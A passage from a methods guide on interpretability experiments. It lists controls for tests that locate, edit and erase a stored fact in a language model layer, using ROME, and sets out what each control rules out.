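| Several phrasings | Use sentences to complete, open questions and true-or-false statements | A site that serves only one type of question |
| Control site | Make the same change in a layer that matters as much for other tasks | Harm that any change to an important layer would cause |
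| Editing or erasing | Erase the fact at layer 12, retrain briefly on other athletes, then ask about Wagner again | Suppression of a fact that the model still stores |

Editing and erasing experiments need a control site as much as ablation does, because ROME could rewrite facts at almost any layer. A successful edit at layer 12 supports the claim that ablation shows where to edit only if the same method does worse at other layers, for instance because it needs a larger change to the weights or fails on rephrased questions. Erasing the fact at layer 12 should keep it lost after retraining, while erasing it at the control site should let it return.

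A relay could still produce many of these results, so the researcher also has to check that the sport is in layer 12's output but not in its input.
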